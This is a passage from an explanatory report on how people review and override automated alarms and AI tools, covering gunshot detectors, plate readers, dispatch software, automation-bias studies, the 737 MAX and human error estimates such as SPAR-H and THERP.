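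Sources disagree about whether police do better without the system. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* dismisses this as a simple before-and-after comparison. That criticism is fair, since staffing and the number of calls could also have changed. Chicago still seems undecided, and in 2026 it was revising a plan to test gunshot detection again (CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026)).

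### Plate readers and the check nobody made

A plate reader is a camera, on a patrol car or a pole, with software that turns number plates into text and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. When it finds a match, the officer sees the text, a photograph of the plate and the reason the vehicle is listed. Police policies commonly tell officers to compare the photograph with the text, and to ask a dispatcher whether the listing is still current, before they stop anyone. An officer driving behind the car can also read the plate directly. The safeguard is purely procedural, since officers can turn on the patrol car's lights and siren without checking.

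One night in March 2009, a license plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen plate. The photograph was too dark and blurred to read. The officers radioed a dispatcher, who confirmed that the number was wanted and belonged to a GMC truck, but this couldn't show that the number was on Green's car. A sergeant then pulled up behind Green at a traffic light, assumed that the first officers had verified the plate, and didn't read all of it. Police ordered Green out at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her.

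A trial judge ruled for the city without a trial, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). The appeals court treated an unconfirmed match as insufficient on its own to justify a stop. It also held that a jury could find the sergeant's reliance on colleagues unreasonable when the plate was in plain view. Under the ruling, courts can consider whether police checked the match, but only after the stop has happened. The city later settled for $495,000.

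The software can also flag the wrong vehicle after reading a plate correctly. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four girls, the youngest aged six, face down in a car park because the number on their SUV matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Comparing the state or the type of vehicle would have cleared them. Aurora paid $1.9 million in 2024 to settle the family's lawsuit.

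Both cases became known because the people involved sued. They show that officers sometimes skip the check, but not how often, because a driver released after two minutes is unlikely to sue. A department could measure this by requiring officers to type in the plate they see before a match counts as verified, and comparing those entries with its records of stops. Officers could still pull over a car without typing in the plate, but the comparison would reveal those stops.

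### When an ambulance dispatcher disagrees

Ambulance services have a more formal way for staff to override software. Many use the Medical Priority Dispatch System, in which a call-taker reads scripted questions and software turns the answers into a code. The main levels run from Alpha, the least urgent, through Bravo, Charlie and Delta to Echo, for patients who may be dying. Each service decides which vehicles to send for each code, and how fast. Call-takers who think the level is too low can override the software and choose a higher one. The new code goes straight into the dispatch system, so this is a technical override.

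Emergency call-takers have much more to go on than a three-second recording, because they can hear the patient's breathing or the caller's panic and can ask another question. In *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability to identify when higher dispatch levels are warranted* (2007), Clawson, Olola and colleagues used a year of data from the London Ambulance Service to test whether call-takers can tell when the script has missed something. Among calls that the software had coded Charlie, they compared those that call-takers had raised to Delta with those they had left alone. They found no significant difference in how often patients were in cardiac arrest or needed an emergency run to hospital. The same was true of calls raised from Delta to Echo.

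They concluded that call-takers can't reliably tell when a patient needs more than the protocol recommends, but the data are too limited to show this. So few calls were upgraded that the results are compatible with upgraded patients having anywhere from about a third to more than twice the odds of an emergency run. Jeff Clawson also invented the protocol, so the study isn't a neutral test of whether people should trust it. Still, it undermines the assumption that an experienced person's override must be an improvement.

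The London service had already been through a failure in which staff were unable to correct the computer. On 26 October 1992, it switched the whole city to new software that was meant to take the details of a call, find the nearest free ambulance and send it. Staff were to step in only for difficult cases. The software needed up-to-date data on every vehicle's location and status. As that data went out of date, the software sent two ambulances to some patients and distant ones to others, and produced error messages faster than staff could deal with them. Worried callers rang back, which added to the load.

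Staff had the authority to intervene, but the official inquiry, which reported in 1993, found that changes to the control room had made it extremely difficult for them to correct the system. The service had rearranged the room and removed the paper slips that allocators used to track ambulances. The next day, the service went back to having people choose the ambulances while the computer handled the calls. This worked until 4 November, when the software crashed because a programming error had gradually used up the server's memory, and the control room returned to paper.

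### AI on the phone line and drones in the air

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers when one sounds like a cardiac arrest. The software alone recognised 85% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it. But its alerts did not clearly help dispatchers. Among the 654 confirmed arrests that it flagged, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93% and those who didn't recognised 90.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

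The program raised far more false alarms than the dispatchers did. Fewer than one in five of its alerts concerned a real cardiac arrest, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert was usually right. Human review is much better documented here than in any of the police systems, because hospitals and ambulance crews find out what was wrong with the patient, while gunshot reviewers and officers using plate readers rarely get such a clear answer.

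Newer products answer the phone themselves. By August 2025, according to TechCrunch, more than a dozen American dispatch centres were using a voice agent from the startup Aurelian for non-emergency calls, such as noise complaints and lost wallets. The agent transfers callers to a person if it detects a real emergency. This reverses the usual order of review, because the software determines which calls a human hears. A false alarm takes a minute of a dispatcher's time, but if the agent mistakes an emergency for a noise complaint, no dispatcher can correct the mistake unless the caller insists on a person or hangs up and dials 911. To find out how often this happens, a centre has to listen to a sample of the calls that the agent did not transfer, since the transferred ones can reveal only false alarms.

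Drones could give reviewers some of the evidence they lack. Some police forces now launch them ahead of patrol cars, and SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes connecting gunshot alerts to these programmes for "early adopter agencies". The letter that opens the report gives no results. If a drone arrives first, a dispatcher can look at the street before deciding how many officers to send and what to tell them. A drone would not have helped in Oviedo, where the supposed gunman was indoors. And if a drone finds an empty street two minutes after a bang, the dispatcher still can't tell whether a gun was fired, as with New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts, because the shooter may have left.

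## Why do people fail to apply an override rule when time is short?

A procedural override works only if somebody carries it out, and that person is often frightened or busy. For example, if the rule is that staff shouldn't report a cancelled gun alert to the police, whoever holds the phone has to notice the cancellation, understand it, recall the rule, judge whether they have the authority to follow it, act on it, and tell anyone they have already alarmed. The table applies these steps to the principal at Kenwood High School.

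| Step | What the principal had to do | How haste gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the text message cancelling the alert | Attention narrows to the most striking thing on the screen |
| Understand | Connect the message with the video | People settle on one explanation and stop looking |
| Recall the rule | Remember that the safety office decides about calling the police | People struggle to retrieve rules they seldom use |
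| Judge authority | Decide whether a principal may sit on a picture of an apparent gun | Asking takes time, so people guess |
| Act | Leave the phone alone, or call off a report already made | The longer the delay, the more there is to undo |
| Tell the others | Let the resource officer know that the alert was cancelled | The others are busy too, and may already be on their way |

The person who presses a cancel button still has to go through most of these steps, even if the button closes every route and no one else has to. Research on hurried decisions therefore applies to buttons as well as rules.

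### Approving a machine's mistakes

Airline pilots, much like alarm reviewers, are supposed to refuse consent when the machine proposes something wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots do this. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while air traffic control sent them instructions called clearances. In this approval design, the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out each clearance and waited for the pilot's consent. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance set incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry out a sound clearance wrongly.

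The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead. They were worst at spotting faulty execution, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft miss such extra actions because they tend to check only the displays they expect to change. For example, when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, and a pilot who doesn't expect this has no reason to check those limits.

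Olson also summarises research showing that people under time pressure use less information or treat it more superficially, give extra weight to whatever seems most important, and stick to one strategy. This may be why the principal at Kenwood, who was focused on the picture, missed the text message.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee remembering it either. Olson describes *inert knowledge*, which pilots have learned but can't retrieve when they need it, particularly for actions they seldom perform. Staff who receive many false alerts get regular practice at leaving cancelled ones alone, but they might have to withdraw a report they have already made to the police only once in a career.

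Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, appears to describe the same experiment. Olson found that low trust in the automation was associated with pilots missing conflicts, as was high trust in air traffic control. Telling staff that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little to help them find those mistakes.

The same researchers surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred approval designs, mainly because they wanted to keep control. But their preference shifted towards veto designs when workload or time pressure was high, or when the task was less critical, presumably because approving every step is a burden. A veto design requires the pilot to notice an unwanted action in time, though, and 78% of those surveyed said automation had surprised them at some point.

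### Automation bias, alone and in pairs

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a machine reports or recommends without checking it enough. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier measured both kinds of error with a simple flight simulator.

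*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

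The aid still helped overall, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They followed it against better evidence even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

A second experiment tested whether working with a partner reduces errors. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Telling students that they must verify every directive made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

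These results are discouraging for anyone relying on a rule such as "always check before you call". They also raise doubts about adding a second officer, as Hawaii did after its false missile alert, although the second student in each pair was also working on multiplication problems. A colleague who has no other task, or who must decide before seeing the first person's decision, might catch more errors.

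Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies military and aviation systems, argued in 2004 that time-critical work makes automation bias worse because people fail to look for information that contradicts the computer's solution. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. In about 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing wrong advice from the AI. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because hurried experts relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people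 rely on automation more or less.

Experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers or unfamiliar tasks, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Volunteers who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to check an AI's advice, so laboratory figures may exaggerate how often a trained dispatcher would accept bad advice.

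*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test on future officers. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

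Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. A good reviewer should give more weight to a well-tested adviser, as the cadets did. Their training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task from the start, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52%. Every timed trial was rushed, so the experiment doesn't show what the cadets would have done with more time to think.

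Kahn and her co-authors also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, which complicates the view that people trust machines too much. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. These rates are probably too high, though the published totals don't show by how much. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about four in nine of those included AI advice. That comes to roughly 520 trials, and the percentages are based on 516, so they seem to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

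### Too early to justify, too late to carry out

Even without a deadline, people can find it hard to decide when to step in. In their 1999 article *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods examined a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while controllers dealt only with exceptions. They showed four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a radar picture and described an incident in which two streams of traffic were about to cross and one aircraft had lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting.

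One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft immediately, but another predicted "a mad scramble". They considered making every pilot announce each manoeuvre, but that would have overwhelmed the controller with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft might have pushed them into the path of those behind. They also considered broadcasting a warning, but nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one of them asked, "do we have to do anything?" The group did not agree on a plan and left the problem to the pilots.

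Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers. A controller who intervenes early disrupts traffic on little evidence and takes back authority that pilots expect to keep, but one who waits for a stronger case may be too late to do anything useful. They doubt that training can remove the dilemma. Controllers also learn little from experience here, because a successful early intervention leaves no evidence that it was needed.

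A discussion among six people about an imaginary control system can't establish how often real controllers would freeze, but people who review alarms face the same choice between acting early on little evidence and waiting for more. Someone who cancels a gun alert after ten seconds may have seen only one blurred image. Checking a second camera gives better grounds for cancelling, but by then somebody else may have phoned the police, and stopping the response means reaching officers who are already driving. Doubts about authority add to the delay, as when Hawaii's staff consulted FEMA about a correction they already had the power to send.

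The form of the control also matters. According to Olson's review, in one study of pilots in computerised cockpits, more than 75% of reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and fewer involved taking manual control. Likewise, one large button serves a reviewer in a hurry better than a menu with a box for entering the reason.

### What false alarms teach

People respond less often to alarms that are less reliable. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues gave students alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms that were genuine, so they ignored many real ones.

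People are also more likely to miss rare threats. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Baltimore County's reviewers almost never see an alert that warrants a police call, so they become practised at cancelling harmless pictures and would have to break that habit if a real gun appeared.

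Frequent false alarms don't always make people careless. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at five American air traffic centres. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to warnings and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers can check a warning against their own radar, but a principal at home with a phone has no independent view of the school grounds.

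People can come to ignore cancellations, just as they do alarms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI program's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also worry that overseers lose the skills they need to catch a mistake, because the machine does the work that would keep them in practice. Someone who receives every gun alert and cancellation but never has to act on them has good reason to stop reading both. When a picture finally looks alarming enough to open, that person is out of the habit of looking for a cancellation.

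### Why passing an alert on feels safer

Someone who stops a real alert may have to explain a death. Someone who passes on a false one can say that they followed the rules and left the decision to the police. Suppose a reviewer thinks an alert has probability p of being real, expects blame M for stopping a real one, and expects blame F for passing on a false one. If blame were the only consideration, the reviewer would pass the alert on when

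p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If missing a real threat would hurt the reviewer 99 times as much as sending a false alarm, the reviewer forwards any alert with more than a 1% chance of being real. If a missed threat harms the public only 19 times as much as an unnecessary police visit, the threshold should be 5%. The reviewer therefore sends police to alerts with a 1% to 5% chance of being real purely for self-protection. These ratios are invented, but the company whose analysts approved the clarinet alert in Florida made a similar choice openly when it told them to send an alert whenever they were unsure.

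The blame an operator faces also depends on whether an alert goes out or is held when the operator does nothing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This tendency adds to the pressure to pass alerts on under a veto design, where the operator must act to stop an alert, and reduces that pressure under an approval design, where the operator must act to send one.

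A computer in the chain can make it even easier to pass on an alert. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm their decisions cause. A person who forwards a screenshot of an alert can feel that the software made the accusation.

People are sometimes blamed for sending a false alert too, as when Hawaii dismissed the officer who sent the false missile alert. But threatening people with consequences is an unreliable way to make them check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This was a correlation found afterwards, so careful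 pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Protecting people who stop an alert in good faith is more promising. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among its principles for human oversight, along with making sure overseers know that they may override the system.

### The cut-out switches on the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the 737 MAX had a technical override between their seats. Its two switches cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. In the Lion Air crash of October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. The switches could stop MCAS, but the pilots first had to recognise that the stabiliser was the problem.

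Boeing assumed that pilots would apply the override almost at once. A 2020 report by the US House Transportation Committee cites company records in which Boeing put a typical reaction at about four seconds and judged that taking more than ten could be catastrophic. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure behind the movement. The test pilots therefore had one symptom to deal with, whereas the Lion Air crew also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall and messages that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

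The symptom was also misleading. Pilots train for a runaway stabiliser that moves continuously, but MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed the nose back up, then started again five seconds later. The Lion Air captain corrected it more than 20 times without using the switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew didn't know it existed. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment in which a conflict with a machine led operators to persist in what they were doing and narrow their attention. The captain's repeated corrections fit that description, although they also kept the aircraft flying until the first officer took over the controls.

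A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, and they did use the switches. An off-duty pilot was travelling in the cockpit and was free to watch while the other two flew. But the crew's written report didn't mention the shaking column or the switches, so the next pilots never learned what had worked.

Before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the fault and the switches. The first officer called for the switches to be used about 35 seconds after the first automatic nose-down movement. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the crew to move the stabiliser with the backup hand wheel. Flight data show that electric power to the stabiliser later came back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. American investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report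 did not adequately address how the crew handled the aircraft. Better control of the speed would have helped, but the override also became much harder to use within a minute, and the switches had no label warning pilots of this.

### When people override a machine correctly

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

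Petrov said in later interviews that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He was an engineer and knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar didn't confirm the launches. Even so, he put the chance of a real attack at about 50%.

Petrov's decision is stronger evidence for expertise than for drills. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that he thought any of them would have passed the warning on. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook up to date, which was unlikely to encourage other officers to do the same. The story is also famous because he was right. An officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a real attack would have deprived his country of its warning.

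A false alarm in the United States on 3 June 1980 is a better example of a drilled team. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed missiles approaching, and crews boarded their aircraft and started the engines. Meanwhile, duty officers followed a set procedure for comparing the display with the sensors, so they did not have to rely on a hunch. They checked with the warning centre that received the satellite and radar data and learned that no sensor had detected a launch. The bombers stayed on the ground, and engineers traced the fault to a failed computer chip.

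Training can also push people towards the wrong decision. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose organisation encouraged a bias towards the machine, with the Navy's AEGIS system, where the bias favoured human judgement. In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait, with about a minute to decide, shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. British investigators noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected AEGIS's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing 290 people.

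The main difference between the successes and these disasters is the chance to compare the machine's report with other information. Petrov and the American duty officers had other sensors and a few minutes to consult them. Lion Air's first crew had a third pilot to watch the instruments. Petrov also had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, which let him notice that the warning didn't fit. Authority mattered too, since judging the warning was part of the job for both him and the American officers. The Vincennes crew also had authority and training, but under stress they gave too little weight to the evidence that could have corrected them.

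A school or an emergency agency can arrange some of these conditions in advance by naming who may stop an alert, giving that person a second camera or a guard to call, and running drills for false alerts as well as real ones. Hawaii's officers had often practised sending the missile warning but had never practised withdrawing it.

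## How can the two kinds of override be compared in numbers?

Hawaii's lack of practice surely made a mistake more likely, but it is hard to say by how much. Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants have to estimate the chance of such mistakes, because they must decide whether an operator is reliable enough to keep a fault from causing an accident. They estimate a *human error probability*, the chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions. For equipment, they use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safeguard doesn't work when needed. The same methods give rough answers for alarms and show which assumptions matter most.

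### Estimating a reviewer's errors with SPAR-H

Idaho National Laboratory developed the SPAR-H method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose analysts use it to assess events at reactors. The analyst divides a task into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking up to a decision, and action, such as pressing a button. Diagnosis starts with an error probability of 0.01 and action with 0.001. The analyst multiplies each figure by factors for eight working conditions. The table shows the main diagnosis multipliers for six of these conditions, from *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007). The other two are fitness for duty, which includes fatigue, and work processes, which include communication among staff.

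| Condition | Favourable | Normal | Adverse | Most adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.1 or less | 1 | 10 (barely adequate) | Certain failure (inadequate) |
| Stress | None | 1 | 2 (high) | 5 (extreme) |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 1 | 2 (moderate) | 5 (high) |
| Training and experience | 0.5 | 1 | 10 (low) | None |
| Procedure | 0.5 | 1 | 5 (poor) or 20 (incomplete) | 50 (no procedure) |
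| Displays and controls | 0.5 | 1 | 10 (poor) | 50 (missing or misleading) |

"Barely adequate" time is about two-thirds of what an average operator needs for the diagnosis. The favourable multipliers for time apply only when a person has more than 30 minutes, so they can never apply to somebody reviewing a gun alert.

As an illustration, suppose a school safety officer has one minute to decide whether a picture shows a gun, and the average reviewer needs 90 seconds. Time is barely adequate, which multiplies the error by 10. The written procedure is unclear about blurred pictures, which multiplies it by 5. Stress is high because lives may be at risk, which multiplies it by 2. If everything else is normal, the result is

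0.01 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 1.0

This would mean that the officer always fails, although the time is only short. One more adverse factor would push the product above 1, which no probability can be. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with several adverse factors. If N is the starting error and C is the product of the multipliers,

corrected error = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here C is 100, so the corrected error is 1 / 1.99, or 0.5025.

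The officer also has to press the right button. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to set aside enough time for the action first and give the diagnosis what remains. Stress is then the only adverse factor for the button, and the action error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The chance that the diagnosis, the action or both go wrong is

0.5025 + 0.002 − (0.5025 × 0.002) = 0.5035

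The officer would therefore fail on about half of such alerts, by misjudging the picture or by not deciding in time. Nearly all of these failures would come from misjudgement, so a better button would hardly help. The next table shows which changes would help if stress stayed high.

| Time to decide | Procedure | Diagnosis error, plain product | Diagnosis error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Poor | 1.00 | 0.50 |
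| One minute | Clear | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Three minutes | Poor | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Three minutes | Clear | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Giving the officer two more minutes reduces errors more than rewriting the procedure does, and doing both reduces them about 25-fold. If the school cut the window to 20 seconds, too short even for a quick reviewer to open and judge the picture, the error probability under SPAR-H would be 1.0 regardless of training or procedures.

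These comparisons are more useful than the probabilities, partly because the correction gives odd results. The method's 2005 manual requires it when three or more factors are adverse, while Whaley and her co-authors use it when the plain product would exceed 1. Without the stress, the example has two adverse factors and an uncorrected diagnosis error of 0.50. High stress should double that, but it also triggers the correction, so the error rises only to 0.5025.

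### THERP's figure for the first ten minutes

Many of the numbers in SPAR-H come from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published as a handbook for nuclear plants in 1983. A table in the handbook gives the estimated chance that a control-room crew has failed to diagnose an abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the alarm | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
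|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 |

SPAR-H's multipliers for time reproduce all of these figures except 0.5. Its developers matched "barely adequate" time to THERP's 20 minutes and skipped the entry for 10 minutes. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, point out that Boring and Blackman gave no reason for this, and suggest a multiplier of 50 for extreme time pressure, where people have barely enough time for the task. Using 50 instead of 10 raises the safety officer's corrected probability of a diagnosis error from 50% to 83%, even though the officer and the picture are the same.

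THERP's table implies even worse results for alarm reviewers, most of whom have a minute or two. By its figures, a reactor crew with two minutes would fail well over half the time. At Kenwood, three reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes. One success is weak evidence about an error rate, but the tasks also differ. A reactor crew has to work out from many instruments what has gone wrong inside a machine it can't see, while a reviewer has to recognise an object. THERP's figures are probably too pessimistic for a sharp picture of an umbrella. They may be about right for a blurred one, when the reviewer has to find another camera and work out what happened.

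Laumann and Rasmussen cite a 1996 comparison in which several other methods all used an error probability of 0.5 for the first minutes after an event but differed on how many minutes that should cover.

### How much credit an operator gets

Chemical companies estimate how much risk reduction they can claim for having an operator respond to an alarm. Many use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies how often a fault occurs by the chance that each independent safeguard fails.

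Suppose the level control on a fuel tank fails once in ten years. If an operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop the filling one time in ten, the tank overflows about once in 100 years. With an automatic shut-off valve alone, which fails one time in 100, it would overflow about once in 1,000 years, and with both safeguards, about once in 10,000. The last figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm and the valve depend on the same level gauge, one broken gauge disables both.

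*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on the engineering site Control.com, explains that the one-in-ten figure for the operator, a tenfold risk reduction, is typically the most that analysts will credit, because human performance varies. To get even that credit, the operator must not have caused the problem, must have time to finish the action before the accident, and must have a clear alarm, written steps and training. The company should also have evidence that the operator can respond in time. Hawaii's emergency agency did not meet the first condition, because it initially relied on the officer who had sent the missile alert to cancel it.

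Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses similar numbers in its guidance on control systems. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring all three, may be able to claim one in 100, but no better. SPAR-H's starting figures for diagnosis and action add up to about 0.011, so a reactor operator under normal conditions roughly matches HSE's best case. A single adverse factor that makes diagnosis errors ten times as likely raises the total to about HSE's typical figure.

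The operator's error isn't the whole of the risk, because the sensor, the alarm and the valve can fail too. If the operator fails one time in ten, and the alarm equipment and the valve each fail one time in 100, the chance that something fails is

1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.118

That is only an 8.5-fold reduction. For the whole arrangement to get the full tenfold credit, the operator has to fail slightly less often than one time in ten.

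When a company claims more than a tenfold reduction, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system. The company must then meet one of the safety integrity levels (SILs) in the international standard IEC 61508, which grade safeguards by how rarely they fail. The table compares these levels with HSE's figures for operators.

| Safeguard | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
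| Operator, typical | 1 in 10 |
| Operator, best case | 1 in 100 |
| Automatic system at SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| Automatic system at SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic system at SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

HSE's guidance mentions both SIL 1 and SIL 2 for alarm systems that include an operator. The equipment could meet SIL 2, but the complete response could not, because it can't be more reliable than the operator, and the best operator reliability HSE gives only just reaches the boundary between the two levels. Derbyshire (2023), in *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component*, describes a more cautious reading of IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, under which operators may form part of a SIL 1 function. The presentation covers a tool for checking whether site conditions justify relying on an operator to respond to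 a tank overfill alarm.

HSE also expects the alarm to be independent of the ordinary control system. It must stand out from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. The written response must be "simple, obvious and invariant", and the company must state and verify the operator's workload and performance. The text message that cancelled the Kenwood alert would not have met these requirements because it was easy to overlook. Deciding whether a blurred object is a gun is not a simple or invariant response either, so a plant inspector would be unlikely to accept a claim that a reviewer provides more than a tenfold risk reduction.

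HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors last updated in December 2020, keeps the same dividing line. Alarms credited with up to a tenfold reduction in risk need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones. Above tenfold, inspectors treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic shutdowns. The guidance leaves it to specialists to decide how reliable to assume an operator is, and warns that human reliability methods are subject to user error.

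### Illustration: one cancellation and fifteen recipients

A procedural override depends on everyone who received the alert, which at Kenwood meant fifteen people. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that all fifteen notice it is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 54%.

The 5% is invented, but it is hardly pessimistic. It is half of HSE's typical figure for a trained operator failing to respond to an alarm, and many of the recipients may be at home or in a car. The next table shows the chance that at least one person misses the message under other assumptions.

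| Recipients | Each misses 1% | Each misses 5% | Each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% | 79% |

The risk for fifteen people falls below 5% only if each misses fewer than one cancellation in 290. Training is unlikely to achieve that, because HSE allows no better than one in 100 even for an operator with exceptional support. Cutting the list to three people who each miss 1% would bring the risk below 5%.

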